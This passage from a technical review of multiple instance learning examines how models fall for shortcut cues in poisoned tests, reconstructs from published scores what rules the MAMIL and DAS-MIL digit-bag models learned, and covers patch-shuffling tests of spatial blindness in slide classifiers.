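A different group of models fails each test. Attention pooling is the most surprising case. It relied completely on the poison in the presence test but learned the correct rule in the two-concept test, which has the same poison, so a model that can learn the absence shortcut doesn't always do so. Attention pooling may have learned the correct rule in the two-concept test because the targets there are easier to recognise. The entries of an A add up to about 32, which is eight standard deviations from the average background instance, compared with four for a shifted target in the presence test.

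Raff and Holt attribute mi-Net's score of 0.000 in the two-concept test to overfitting. They say that a flexible network can divide the range of high scores in complicated ways to fit the training bags. They also found that leaving the poison out of the test bags didn't change mi-Net's result, so the poison didn't cause it.

But overfitting can't produce an AUC of 0.000 in a model that takes the maximum of fixed instance scores. In the test data described by the pseudocode, every negative bag consists of one A or one B, plus some background. A positive bag has at least one of each, a similar amount of background, and poison. Its maximum should generally be at least as high, whatever scores the network has learned, so the AUC should be at least 0.5, apart from sampling noise. Either the implementation of mi-Net or the bags that Raff and Holt generated must have differed from the description,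 so the AUC of 0.000 is not good evidence about max pooling.

However, max pooling can produce a frequency shortcut. The scores of individual targets vary a little, so the highest of 37 scores will usually exceed the highest of three. If a model scores A and B alike, each of the 40 targets in two such bags is equally likely to have the highest score. The positive bag then scores higher with a probability of 3 in 40, which gives an AUC of 0.075. Two of the older methods had test AUCs close to this, at 0.054 for mi-SVM and 0.093 for MissSVM.

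The frequency test has its own complication, because its negative test bags are unlike anything in the training data. A model that ranked training bags purely by the number of targets would have an AUC of about 0.94. The graph network reached 0.995 and NSK 1.000, so both must have learned more than the count, yet both scored 0.000 at test. They may have learned a nearly correct rule for small bags that failed when a bag contained dozens of copies. That would still make them unreliable on large bags, but it isn't quite the same as having learned to count instead of telling A from B.

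Some of the failures are also too close to 0.5 to interpret. If half of the 10,000 test bags are positive, the AUC of a model that guesses at random typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.006. The mi-Net AUC of 0.496 is within that range, but the attention pooling AUC of 0.477 differs from 0.5 by about four times that amount. CausalMIL does not fail any of the three tests, but only the presence test shows that it learned the right rule. Its training AUCs on the other two were about 0.75, which is what a model gets if it recognises only A or only B and gives every bag that contains it the same high score.

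### Later runs of the tests

Dhrubo and colleagues ran all three tests on a new model, VSA-MIL, in 2025. Like Raff and Holt, they blame the unconstrained layer that most models apply after pooling. Their model converts each instance to a long vector and replaces this with the nearest of a small set of representative vectors. It then compares these with several learned concept vectors. For each concept, it takes the best match among the instances in the bag, and the bag's score depends on the concept with the weakest best match. If $v_j$ is the vector for instance $j$, $c_k$ is the vector for concept $k$ and $b$ is a constant, the score is

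$$g = \min_{k} \, \max_{j} \; v_j^{\top} c_k + b .$$

Adding an instance can raise some of the maxima but can't lower any, so it can't lower $g$. Because $g$ is the minimum of these maxima, it is high only when every concept has a match, as a threshold rule like "at least one A and at least one B" requires. A plain maximum over instance scores can't express that rule.

VSA-MIL had AUCs of 0.987 in the presence test, 0.873 in the two-concept test and 0.915 in the frequency test. It did much better than CausalMIL on the threshold rules, but attention pooling outperformed VSA-MIL on two concepts, and MI-Net and TransMIL outperformed it on frequency. No other network in the table had an AUC well above 0.5 on all three tests.

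The paper's pseudocode gives a different formula from its written description. The pseudocode formula takes the best concept for each instance and then the minimum over instances, so an extra instance can never raise the score. Such a model could use the absence of poison but not the presence of a target. The 0.987 result in the presence test therefore suggests that the experiments followed the written description.

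A version of the presence test on real images gave similar results. In *Attention Is Not What You Need*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024) used Camelyon16, a breast cancer metastasis dataset with 270 training slides and 129 test slides. They strengthened the green channel in a random 20% of the patches of each normal slide in the training set, and of each tumour slide in the test set. Every model they tested that pools vectors into a slide representation failed. The cue was still artificial and perfectly correlated with the label, but the result shows that the problem can occur with real images as well as with vectors of random numbers.

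The software library torchmil includes all three tests as ready-made datasets. Its *Single Concept Standard dataset*, for the presence test, lets users choose the length of the vectors and the number of background instances. As Harvey and colleagues point out, the tests don't examine dependence between instances. They therefore can't show whether a model has learned the right arrangement.

### When the absence of something is real evidence

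The training data in the presence test don't favour the target rule over the poison rule. If the poison stood for a structure found in all healthy tissue, and the disease consisted of losing it, the correct rule for the same training bags and labels would be "contains no poison". MI-Net would then be right about every test bag, and mi-Net would be wrong.

Calling the poison rule a shortcut therefore requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Raff and Holt argue that ignoring the standard assumption is risky if one knows it to be true, as when a diagnosis of cancer requires cancerous cells. A model that then treats the absence of something harmless as a sign of cancer has learned a rule that must be wrong, even if it scores well.

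Other tasks do not meet the standard assumption, such as Konstantinov and Utkin's task of finding a 9 with no 3 beside it. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (Möllers, Sextro and colleagues, 2026) uses bags of digits whose label depends on the balance between positive and negative digits, so adding a digit can change the label in either direction. Simply taking the maximum of separate instance scores is the wrong design for both tasks.

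Labels in pathology don't always fit the assumption either. One widely used dataset has 1,054 slides of two lung cancer subtypes, and a slide doesn't belong to one subtype just because it lacks signs of the other. Liu and colleagues, who otherwise argue for taking the maximum patch score, average the scores on this dataset.

Möllers and colleagues describe the choice of model as a trade-off. Flexible models such as attention pooling may overfit with only a few dozen labelled bags, while restrictive ones may not suit the task. A single instance determines a bag's label in six of their twelve benchmarks, and several instances together determine it in the other six.

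The constraint can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Dhrubo and colleagues compared VSA-MIL with DSMIL, an attention-based model without the constraint, on six sets of medical images. DSMIL had the higher AUC on four of them. On Camelyon16 it scored 0.894, compared with 0.856 for VSA-MIL and 0.740 for CausalMIL. On a set of prostate slides, VSA-MIL scored higher, with 0.934 to DSMIL's 0.872.

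Dhrubo and colleagues say that unconstrained models get higher scores because they can use forbidden signals. This is possible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A less restricted model may simply be better at recognising tumours, and either explanation would produce higher scores on an ordinary test set. Distinguishing between them requires test data in which the suspected cue appears with the opposite label from the one it had in training, as in the poisoned slides.

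A model can satisfy the assumption and still be inaccurate. Raff and Holt recommend starting with CausalMIL or mi-Net. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of mi-Net on slides, it often classified a training slide correctly but misclassified its patches, and it frequently misclassified both the test slides and their patches.

### Cues found only in positive bags

In both poison tests, the cue accompanies the negative label during training. The forks in the previous section accompanied the positive label, since they appeared in photographs with spoons. Raff and Holt didn't test this arrangement, but the inequality implies that max pooling gives no protection against it. The model can learn to give forks a high score just as it can learn to give spoons one, because "contains a fork" has the form that the standard assumption allows.

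Suppose the poison were in every positive training bag and no negative one, then moved to the negative bags at test. A model that takes the maximum could reach an AUC of 1.000 in training by giving poison a high score and everything else a low one. Its test AUC would then be 0.000, like MI-Net's in the original test. If it had instead learned to give targets and poison equally high scores, every test bag would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

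As in the previous section, only negative bags that contain the cue can exclude this kind of rule. A bag scores at least as high as every instance in it, so a negative bag with a fork can score low only if the fork scores low.

A few such bags may not be enough in practice. In the running example, a model that accepts either the target or the cue is already 97.5% accurate, so ordinary training may stop near that rule.

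Taking the maximum might even make a cue harder to unlearn, because training then adjusts the model only through the highest-scoring instance in each bag, whereas with mean pooling every instance contributes. If a model has learned to recognise the fork first, the fork will have the highest score in most positive photographs, and the spoon next to it won't affect the update. In the running example, only the 25 positive bags that lack the cue would then train the model directly on the target. Dhrubo and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with their concept vectors, where one dominant concept could keep the others from learning anything.

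A cue can also affect every instance in a bag, as the staining of a slide does. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that takes the maximum can't fit its training slides by relying on the stain, because staining varies among both tumour slides and normal ones. This argument depends on the data as much as on the maximum. If one laboratory had prepared all the tumour slides and another all the normal ones, every patch of a tumour slide could carry its laboratory's tint. A model that gave a high score to any patch with that tint would fit the training labels perfectly without recognising tumour cells.

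## Misclassified bags in the neighbouring-digits experiments

Raff and Holt deliberately added the poison to their bags, but a cue can also get into a dataset unintentionally, because many targets have parts. If a bag is positive when it has a 9 next to a 3, every positive bag contains both digits, while most negative bags lack at least one. A model can therefore classify many bags correctly by detecting one part of the target, or both parts regardless of their positions. Konstantinov and Utkin's digit experiments are useful here because we can calculate each wrong rule's score from the labelling rule.

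### Four rules for rows of digits

All four of their datasets consist of rows of 6 to 12 MNIST digits. Only the rule for the label changes:

| Dataset | A bag is positive if it contains | Expected share of positive bags |
|---|---|---|
| Any 9 | a 9 | 60.4% |
| Pair | a 9 next to a 3, in either order | 13.9% |
| Lone 9 | a 9 with no 3 beside it | 52.5% |
| Lone 9 and lone 7 | a 9 with no 3 beside it and a 7 with no 4 beside it | 27.5% |

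The shares in the last column are calculations, not published figures. They assume that all ten digits are equally likely in every place, that the digits are independent, and that the seven bag sizes are equally common.

For the pair dataset, let $q_n$ be the probability that a row of $n$ digits has no 9 next to a 3. Take a row of $n-1$ digits without such a pair and add one digit. If the row ends in a 9 or a 3, one digit in ten would complete a pair. If it ends in anything else, any digit is safe. This gives

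$$q_n = 0.9\,q_{n-1} + 0.08\,q_{n-2}, \qquad q_0 = q_1 = 1 .$$

The share of positive bags, $1 - q_n$, rises from 9.0% for rows of 6 to 18.7% for rows of 12 and averages 13.9% over the seven sizes. Similar recursions give the shares for the two datasets with lone digits.

### How MAMIL describes a digit's neighbours

Konstantinov and Utkin compared their model, MAMIL (multi-attention multiple instance learning), with plain attention pooling, the 2018 model of Ilse and colleagues. Both models use the same small convolutional network as the encoder. Plain attention pooling ignores the order of the digits.

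MAMIL adds information about each digit's neighbours before pooling. Let $F_i$ be the vector for digit $i$, which has 128 entries, and let $N_i$ be the set of its neighbours. In a row these are the digits to its left and right, and in a picture they are the patches around it, up to eight. The model computes a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors:

$$B_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} F_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{t \in N_i} \exp(s_{it})}, \qquad s_{ij} = F_i^{\top} \tanh(V F_j).$$

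It then joins the digit's own vector to this summary to form a longer vector, $T_i = (F_i, B_i)$, with 256 entries.

In the rows 9, 3, 1, 7 and 9, 1, 3, 7, the 9 has only one neighbour, so its summary is the vector of the 3 in the first row and the vector of the 1 in the second. The long vector for the 9 therefore differs between the two rows, and a classifier can use the difference. A 9 in the middle of a row has two neighbours, and the learned matrix $V$ determines how much each contributes. If training gives a neighbouring 3 a score of 2 and the digit on the other side a score of 0, the 3 makes up 88% of the summary.

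A weighted average doesn't record which neighbour was on the left, but this doesn't matter here because the rules accept either order. Konstantinov and Utkin considered treating each digit and its neighbours as one enlarged instance, but rejected this because the order of the neighbours would then matter and the number of neighbours can vary.

The rest of MAMIL is an elaborate form of attention pooling with ten learned vectors, called templates. Each template gives every $T_i$ a weight and produces a weighted average over the bag. A final attention step then combines the ten averages into one vector for the classifier. A penalty during training pushes the templates apart so that they can respond to different kinds of instance.

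None of these later steps uses position, but position is no longer needed once each digit's vector includes its neighbours. "A 9 next to a 3" is then a property of a single enlarged instance, so the pair dataset satisfies the standard assumption, as does the lone-9 dataset. The labels in the dataset with lone 9s and lone 7s then follow a threshold rule with two concepts.

The published scores are as follows:

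| Dataset | Plain attention: accuracy | Plain attention: F1 | MAMIL: accuracy | MAMIL: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 9 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Pair | 0.806 | 0.581 | 0.987 | 0.945 |
| Lone 9 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Lone 9 and lone 7 | 0.874 | 0.601 | 0.866 | 0.913 |

MAMIL's advantage could in principle come from its templates or its neighbour summaries. But without using arrangement, no model can exceed 96.7% accuracy on the pair dataset, even if it recognises every digit perfectly. When a row of $n$ digits contains exactly one 9 and one 3, the two are neighbours with probability $2/n$. A model that ignores arrangement must give the same answer wherever they are, so it does best by calling all these bags negative, which misclassifies a fraction $2/n$ of them. Averaged over the bag sizes, these errors alone affect 3.3% of all bags.

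The same limit applies to the lone-9 dataset, where moving the only 3 next to the only 9 makes a positive bag negative. MAMIL's accuracy was 98.7% on pairs and 98.0% on lone 9s, so it must have used the arrangement of the digits unless the test bags were very unusual.

### What plain attention pooling probably learned

Konstantinov and Utkin publish no confusion matrix, the table that counts right and wrong answers separately for positive and negative bags. What the plain model learned is therefore a matter of reconstruction. Accuracy and F1 together contain more information than they seem to, however. Let $E$ be the share of all bags that the model gets wrong, and let $P$ be the share that it correctly calls positive. Then

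$$F_1 = \frac{2P}{2P + E}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{F_1 \, E}{2(1 - F_1)} .$$

For plain attention pooling on the pair dataset, $E$ is 0.194 and $F_1$ is 0.581, so $P$ is about 13.5% of all bags. If 13.9% of bags are positive, the model wrongly labelled only about 0.5% of all bags negative and 18.9% positive. That is, it found nearly 97% of the positive bags and misclassified 22% of the negative ones.

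This closely resembles a model that checks whether the bag contains a 9 and a 3 anywhere. The probability that both digits are in a row of $n$ is $1 - 2(0.9^n) + 0.8^n$, which averages 35.6%. All the positive bags are among them, so the rule has no misses and its false alarms make up the difference between 35.6% and 13.9%:

| Rule | Share of bags called positive | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
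| A 9 and a 3 anywhere | 35.6% | 0.784 | 0.563 |
| A 3 anywhere | 60.4% | 0.535 | 0.375 |
| Always negative | 0% | 0.861 | 0 |
| Plain attention pooling, published scores | 32.4% (reconstructed) | 0.806 | 0.581 |

"A 9 anywhere" would score the same as "a 3 anywhere", so the plain model can't have relied on just one of the digits. The match with the rule for both digits also doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Many programming functions that draw a random whole number exclude the upper limit, so there may have been no bags with 12 digits. In that case the rule would score 0.80 and 0.57, slightly closer to the published figures.

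This reconstruction is odd because the rule "a 9 and a 3 anywhere" and the plain model are both less accurate than calling every bag negative. A bag with one 9 and one 3 has at most a one-in-three chance of being positive, so a well-calibrated model would score it below 0.5 and classify it as negative.

Giving positive and negative bags equal total weight in training would explain this. Each of the rarer positive bags would then count about six times as much as a negative one, and the weighted probability that a bag with one 9 and one 3 is positive would be 76% in a row of 6 and 55% in a row of 12. Additional 9s or 3s only make a neighbouring pair more likely. With equal weights, "a 9 and a 3 anywhere" is therefore the best rule for a model that ignores arrangement. But Konstantinov and Utkin's printed loss function has no such weights. They may have balanced the training bags or lowered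 the threshold for a positive answer, but the published scores don't show which.

The plain model's wrong rule already limits its accuracy to about 0.8 on ordinary test bags, whereas MI-Net's failure appeared only when the poison moved. More training data wouldn't help the plain model because its design can't express the right rule.

On the lone-9 dataset, the rule "any 9" is closer to a proper shortcut, with an accuracy of 0.922 and an F1 of 0.931. It is wrong only when a bag contains 9s and every one of them has a 3 beside it, which happens in 7.8% of bags. An evaluator who saw 92% accuracy might well conclude that the model had learned the task and sometimes misread a digit. On a test set where half the bags were positive and the other half all contained 9s, each with a 3 beside it, "any 9" would get exactly half the bags right.

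Plain attention pooling scored 0.909 and 0.910, about what "any 9" would score with a few misread digits, but the types of error match less well. The formula for $P$ gives 46.0%, so if 52.5% of the test bags were positive, the model's misses made up 6.5% of all bags and its false alarms 2.6%. "Any 9" should produce no misses and false alarms on 7.8%.

The two can be reconciled if the test set had fewer positive bags than expected. With 47% positive, the model's misses would fall to 1.0% and its false alarms would rise to 8.1%, much as "any 9" predicts. MAMIL's scores on the same dataset are only possible if between 44% and 51% of its test bags were positive, so 47% is plausible. A share that low could easily occur by chance in a test set of 100 bags but is unlikely in one of 1,000, and the published table doesn't give the number of bags. "Any 9" is still the most natural guess for a model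 that can't use arrangement, but the scores for the pair dataset are better evidence of what this model learned.

### Sorting errors by target and cue

A list of the misclassified bags would answer most of these questions. Sorting them by whether the target and the suspected cue are each present usually gives four kinds of bag. A model that relies on a separate cue, such as the forks, misclassifies the two kinds that contain only the cue or only the target.

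When the cue is part of the target, one of the four kinds doesn't exist, since no bag can have a 9 next to a 3 without having a 3. A model that relies on part of a target therefore has no reason to miss positive bags, and its characteristic errors are all false alarms. This is what the pair dataset looks like under several rules:

| Kind of bag | Label | Share of bags | "A 9 and a 3 anywhere" | "A 3 anywhere" | True rule, some digits misread |
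|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 3 | Negative | 39.6% | Always right | Always right | Occasionally wrong |
| A 3 but no 9 | Negative | 24.8% | Always right | Always wrong | Occasionally wrong |
| Both, never side by side | Negative | 21.6% | Always wrong | Always wrong | Occasionally wrong |
| A 9 next to a 3 | Positive | 13.9% | Always right | Always right | Occasionally wrong |

The relevant error rate is the one within each kind of bag. If all the plain model's false alarms fell on bags that contained both digits but not next to each other, it would have been wrong about nearly 90% of those bags. Misread digits could not plausibly cause such a high rate, because the same type of model with the same encoder got only 2.7% of bags wrong on the any-9 dataset.

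Comparing error counts instead of error rates can mislead, because a model that misreads a digit can misclassify the same bags as a model with the wrong rule. In the lone-9 dataset, the right rule and "any 9" disagree on bags in which every 9 has a 3 beside it. A model with the right rule will call such a bag positive if it misreads the 3 as an 8. If it misreads 2% of 3s this way, it will misclassify roughly 2% of the bags with a single 9 and a single 3 next to it, while a model using "any 9" will misclassify all of them.

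Some digits are misread more often than others. A row with several 4s, which are easy to mistake for 9s, is more likely to contain a misreading than a row of zeros, but a 3 at the far end of the row shouldn't make a 4 more likely to be misread as a 9.

The overall scores allow a rough version of this comparison. MAMIL's error rates on the first three datasets were 1.7%, 1.3% and 2.0%, as expected if the main limit were the difficulty of reading digits. Plain attention pooling had error rates of 2.7%, 19.4% and 9.1%. The digits were no harder to read in the pair dataset, so most of the extra errors must have come from the rule.

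### Misread digits in MAMIL's errors

Konstantinov and Utkin base their own explanation of MAMIL's errors on sample bags sorted by true and predicted label. They conclude that MAMIL looks for the right pair but fails because it misclassifies digits. In the bags where it missed the pair, they think it misclassified the 9, or recognised the 9 but misclassified the 3 beside it. In the bags that it wrongly labelled positive, they think it classified similar-looking digits as 9s.

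The most detailed example is a row in which a 5 has a 3 on its left. The 5 looks somewhat like a 9, and MAMIL called the bag positive. Misreading the 5 as a 9 explains this well, but the 3 may instead have made the difference. Every digit's long vector includes its neighbours, so training could have produced a model that classifies a bag as positive on weak evidence of a 9 when there is strong evidence of a 3 next to it. In that case, the same 5 beside a 2 might not have counted as a 9.

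Both explanations predict the 3 beside the 5, so its presence doesn't favour the second. In the pair dataset, misreading a 5 as a 9 changes the answer only if there's a 3 next to it. Misread 5s elsewhere in the row cause no error, so they never appear among the misclassified bags. A false alarm caused by misreading one digit as a 9 will therefore always show a 3 (or a digit the model misread as a 3) beside it, even if the neighbours don't affect how the model reads a digit.

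A single misclassified bag is compatible with both explanations. One could distinguish them by editing the bag and running MAMIL again, to compare how often it treats the same image of a 5 as a 9 with and without a 3 next to it.

The lone-9 dataset provides somewhat better evidence. In Konstantinov and Utkin's sample false alarms, the bags contain no 9, and MAMIL mistook a 4 for one. A model that had learned "any 9" would mostly have raised false alarms on bags with real 9s, each beside a 3. There are only a few of these samples, but they are consistent with MAMIL's accuracy of 98.0%, which is higher than any model that ignores arrangement should reach.

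The importance scores that Konstantinov and Utkin print under each digit are less informative. In the positive bags that MAMIL classified correctly, the 9 has the highest score, but it would probably also have a high score if the model had learned the rule "any 9" or "a 9 and a 3 anywhere".

The formula for these scores also has a problem as printed. A digit contributes to the bag's vector directly and through its neighbours' summaries. If $w_i$ is the total weight of $T_i$ in the bag's vector, the importance of digit $i$ should be

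$$v_i = w_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ji}\, w_j ,$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is digit $i$'s share of the summary for its neighbour $j$. The paper has $\alpha_{ij}$ instead, which is the neighbour's share of digit $i$'s own summary. This may be only a slip in the notation. If the code does the same, a 3 that strongly influences the vector of the 9 next to it could get too little credit, or too much.

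The captions and descriptions of the sample bags also contradict each other in several places. One group from the lone-9 dataset is captioned as negative bags that MAMIL classified correctly. According to the text, the same bags contain 9s without adjacent 3s, so they are positive, and MAMIL misclassified them. The text is probably right, because a later group has the same caption, and if both captions were correct there would be no examples of positive bags that MAMIL missed.

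MAMIL correctly classified another group of positive bags from the same dataset. According to the text, these bags are positive because they have a 9 next to a 3, which is the rule for the pair dataset, but none of the 9s that MAMIL recognised has a 3 beside it.

In discussing pair bags that MAMIL correctly called negative, the text says the model detected a 3 next to a 9 in one row but misread the 9. If it had detected a pair there, it should have called the bag positive. Perhaps the model gave the digit a high weight without treating it as a 9, but the paper doesn't explain this. None of these slips affects the scores in the table, but they make the account of individual errors less reliable.

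### Scores that don't fit together

The dataset with lone 9s and lone 7s has a more serious problem. MAMIL's F1 there is 0.312 higher than that of plain attention pooling, but its accuracy is lower, at 0.866 compared with 0.874. Konstantinov and Utkin emphasise the F1 gain on this dataset, which they call the most restrictive condition, and say that MAMIL outperforms plain attention pooling on all four datasets.

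These numbers cannot all be correct for the same test set, although one model can in general have a lower accuracy and a higher F1 than another. The formula for $P$ gives the lowest possible share of positive bags, since every bag correctly called positive is positive. Adding the error share $E$ gives the highest possible share, reached if every error was a missed positive bag. The share of positive test bags must have been between 9% and 22% for plain attention pooling and between 70% and 84% for MAMIL. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops checks of this kind for 20 common scores. If scores fail a check, either they are wrong or the experiment differed from what readers assume.

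Neither range includes the 27.5% that the labelling rule should produce. One possible explanation for MAMIL's figure is that the F1 refers to the negative bags, which should make up 72.5% of the total. Another is that the labels required a lone 9 or a lone 7 instead of both, which would make 77.6% of bags positive. Both values fall in MAMIL's range, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between the two explanations.

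The difference of 0.312 is therefore not evidence that MAMIL handles this rule better. MAMIL's accuracy isn't encouraging either, because a model that only checks for a 9 and a 7 anywhere in the bag should have an accuracy of about 0.92 if the labels follow the stated rule. The same doubt applies to Konstantinov and Utkin's experiment with different numbers of templates, where F1 on this dataset was highest with six.

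The pair dataset has a much smaller discrepancy. Allowing for rounding, MAMIL's scores imply that at most 13.1% of test bags are positive, while those of plain attention pooling imply at least 13.4%. This gap is too small to change the comparison, and could easily come from drawing new random bags for each model or averaging the scores over several runs.

### When distance decides the label

Whether "both digits anywhere" is a wrong rule depends on the dataset. In the digit bags that Möllers and colleagues call adjacent pairs, "adjacent" means consecutive numbers, such as 1 and 2, and a bag is positive if it contains both. *CAR-MIL* (2026), a paper on training attention models, uses a similar rule for its "Adjacent Pairs" bags, in which a 4 counts as evidence for one of the classes only if the bag also contains a 3. A model that ignores arrangement can learn both rules perfectly, so readers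 can't tell from the name alone whether a dataset tests arrangement.

In *Deep Multiple Instance Learning with Distance-Aware Self-Attention*, Wölflein, Magister and colleagues (2023) designed a test in which position clearly matters. They placed MNIST digits at random on a larger image, without overlaps, and called the dataset MNIST-COLLAGE. A bag is positive if it contains a 0 and a 1 whose centres are within a set distance of each other. In an inverted version, the two digits must be further apart than a set distance. The dataset has 300 training bags and 100 test bags, and half of each set is positive.

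This design has some advantages over the rows of digits. The two labels are equally common, so a model that always gives the same answer is right only half the time. Wölflein and colleagues also counted the test bags misclassified by the obvious wrong rule, which labels a bag positive if it contains a 0 and a 1 anywhere. Twelve of the 100 bags are negative despite containing both digits, so the rule is 88% accurate.

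Their own model, DAS-MIL, uses self-attention, which replaces each instance's vector with a weighted average over all the instances in the bag. The weights depend on how well two instances match. DAS-MIL also makes them depend on the distance $\delta_{ij}$ between the instances, by adding learned vectors of the form

$$b_{ij} = \phi(\delta_{ij})\, u + \big(1 - \phi(\delta_{ij})\big)\, v .$$

Here $\phi$ is a smooth step function whose steepness and midpoint the model learns. On one side of the step $b_{ij}$ is close to $u$, and on the other it is close to $v$, so the model can treat a nearby 1 differently from a distant 1. This formula applies to every pair of digits in the collage, whereas MAMIL's summary covers only immediate neighbours. DAS-MIL then takes the maximum of each entry across the vectors and classifies the result.

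The average test accuracies over five runs were:

| Model | Information about position | Collage | Inverted collage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | None | 0.740 | 0.692 |
| Maximum of vectors | None | 0.828 | 0.788 |
| Self-attention | None | 0.848 | 0.786 |
| Self-attention with Fourier encoding | Coordinates | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| TransMIL | Coordinates | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Graph network (MIL-GNN) | Relative positions | 0.656 | 0.756 |
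| Self-attention with ten distance bins | Distances | 0.926 | 0.846 |
| DAS-MIL | Distances | 0.958 | 0.906 |

On the ordinary collage, every model without position information scored below 88%, and so did the models with coordinates. Wölflein and colleagues infer that coordinates are a poor way to convey distance. TransMIL's result probably has another cause as well. It may have overfitted the 300 training bags, since it had a training accuracy of 0.957 and about a hundred times as many parameters as most of the other models.

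A model can score below 88% without having followed the rule "a 0 and a 1 anywhere". Self-attention without positions came within about three bags of the score that rule would get, which is consistent with following the rule and misreading a few digits. Attention pooling fell 14 bags short of that score. Its training accuracy was only 0.799, so it hadn't learned to detect the two digits reliably, and its score is poor evidence about how it handles distance. On Konstantinov and Utkin's rows of digits, the same type of model came much closer to the corresponding rule.

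Models that ignore distance can also exceed 88%. A collage with several 0s and several 1s is more likely to have a 0 close to a 1, so the number of copies gives a hint about the label. The AUCs suggest that some models used this hint. The rule "a 0 and a 1 anywhere" has an AUC of 0.88, but the model that takes the maximum of the vectors reached 0.905 without any information about position. It must therefore have ranked positive bags above the twelve misleading negative ones at least 60% of the time. Later digit tests, such as the one in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), remove this hint by giving every bag the same mix of digits.

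DAS-MIL's score is easier to interpret. It got about four test bags wrong on average, so it classified at least about eight of the twelve misleading bags correctly. The rule "a 0 and a 1 anywhere" gets all twelve wrong. An experiment with parts of the model held fixed also suggests that DAS-MIL uses distance. Replacing the learned distance vectors with fixed random ones lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points on the ordinary collage and 1 point on the inverted one, but fixing the steepness and midpoint of $\phi$ made the results significantly worse. The model apparently needs to learn where "near" ends, but can use almost any two vectors to distinguish near from far.

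Wölflein and colleagues also examined the attention weights for a positive bag with two 0s and two 1s, where only one pair was close enough to count. They used a version of DAS-MIL without one of the distance terms because its weights are easier to interpret. The pair that decides the label had high weights, and the other 0s and 1s did not. A 6 and a 1 also had raised weights, which the researchers attributed to the 6 being round like a 0. This resembles MAMIL's 5 beside a 3 and is just as ambiguous, since one picture can't show whether the 6 would have passed for a 0 without a 1 in the bag.

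## Why models built to use position often ignore it

Plain attention pooling couldn't learn to detect a 9 beside a 3 because its input didn't include the digits' positions. Many slide classifiers do receive positional information, often as a graph that connects neighbouring patches, which allows them to use the patches' arrangement but doesn't force them to.

A model can easily lose information about how patches are arranged. Suppose six patches form a ring, and each has the value 1 if it contains tumour and 0 if it doesn't. A simple graph layer replaces each value with the average of the patch and its two neighbours. If the three tumour patches lie together (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the new values are 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. If tumour and normal patches alternate, the new values alternate between 1/3 and 2/3. Both rings still have a mean of 1/2, so taking the mean at this point preserves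 only the proportion of tumour patches.

To detect the cluster, the model needs a nonlinear step before pooling. For example, a unit that outputs the amount by which a value exceeds 2/3 gives 1/3 for the patch in the middle of the cluster and 0 everywhere in the alternating ring. Graph networks have such steps, but training has to find a useful threshold, whereas the model can measure the amount of tumour without one.

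### Shuffling the positions of patches

In May 2026, Li and Su published a test of whether models ignore position in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*. They keep every patch's vector and randomly reassign the coordinates, so the composition stays the same but each patch gets new neighbours. They call a model spatially blind if this shuffling barely changes its predictions or its score on a task where arrangement matters.

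One dataset has 1,021 breast cancer slides, and the task is to tell ductal from lobular carcinoma. Lobular tumour cells tend to grow in single file, so their arrangement should help. But complete shuffling barely changed the AUC of several strong models, including TransMIL and DSMIL, which both had an AUC of about 0.98 before shuffling.

In November 2026, Li, Su and five co-authors narrowed the interpretation of this result. They pointed out that a model that never receives coordinates has the same input after shuffling, so its output can't change. This is true of attention pooling and DSMIL. They therefore added two models that do depend on coordinates, and rebuilt the models' inputs after shuffling. PatchGCN uses a graph of neighbouring patches, and 2DMambaMIL reads the patches as a two-dimensional sequence.

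The table below combines the two papers' results and gives the change in AUC after complete shuffling. ResTopoMIL is Li and Su's own model. The breast lesion task is to distinguish benign, atypical and malignant tissue, the prostate task is to grade tumours, and the lung task is to distinguish two cancer subtypes.

| Model | Information about position | Breast lesions | Prostate | Lung | Breast cancer |
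|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | None | +0.0004 | −0.0004 | +0.0002 | Plotted only |
| DSMIL | None | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | Plotted only |
| TransMIL | Order of the list | −0.0025 | −0.0018 | −0.0017 | Plotted only |
| 2DMambaMIL | Coordinates | −0.0078 | −0.0073 | −0.0032 | −0.0046 |
| PatchGCN | Coordinates | −0.0218 | −0.0147 | −0.0069 | −0.0101 |
| ResTopoMIL | Coordinates | −0.0656 | −0.0374 | −0.0143 | −0.0329 |

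Attention pooling received the same input both times, so the tiny changes in its results must come from something other than position, such as randomness in the evaluation.

*TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) is a less obvious case because it includes a component designed to encode spatial information, but that component doesn't take coordinates as input. It repeats the first few patches until their number is a perfect square, arranges the list in a square grid and applies convolutions, which combine each cell with the cells around it. A slide with 8,800 patches gives a grid 94 cells wide, so the patch below another in the grid is 94 places later in the list. If the list follows the rows of the slide, the patch below it on the slide may be 20 or 200 places later, depending on how wide the tissue is at that point.

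In *SAC-MIL*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of models that use a patch's place in the list, because tissue has an irregular shape. According to Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles*, most MIL methods also shuffle the patches before pooling. A patch's place in the grid is then unrelated to its place on the slide. TransMIL may therefore never have had the patches' real positions, so its tiny changes under the shuffling test don't show that it failed to learn from them.

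PatchGCN and 2DMambaMIL did receive coordinates, and their scores on breast cancer fell by only about 0.01 and 0.005. That could mean that the models ignore useful information about arrangement, or that composition is enough to classify these slides. The second explanation is plausible here because CLAM, a variant of attention pooling that receives no coordinates, had an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.984 for ResTopoMIL. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between these scores.

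Arrangement seems to matter more for the prostate slides, where the grade depends on how well the tumour forms glands. ResTopoMIL's AUC there was 0.943, significantly higher than the 0.931 for DSMIL, the best of the compared models that don't use coordinates.

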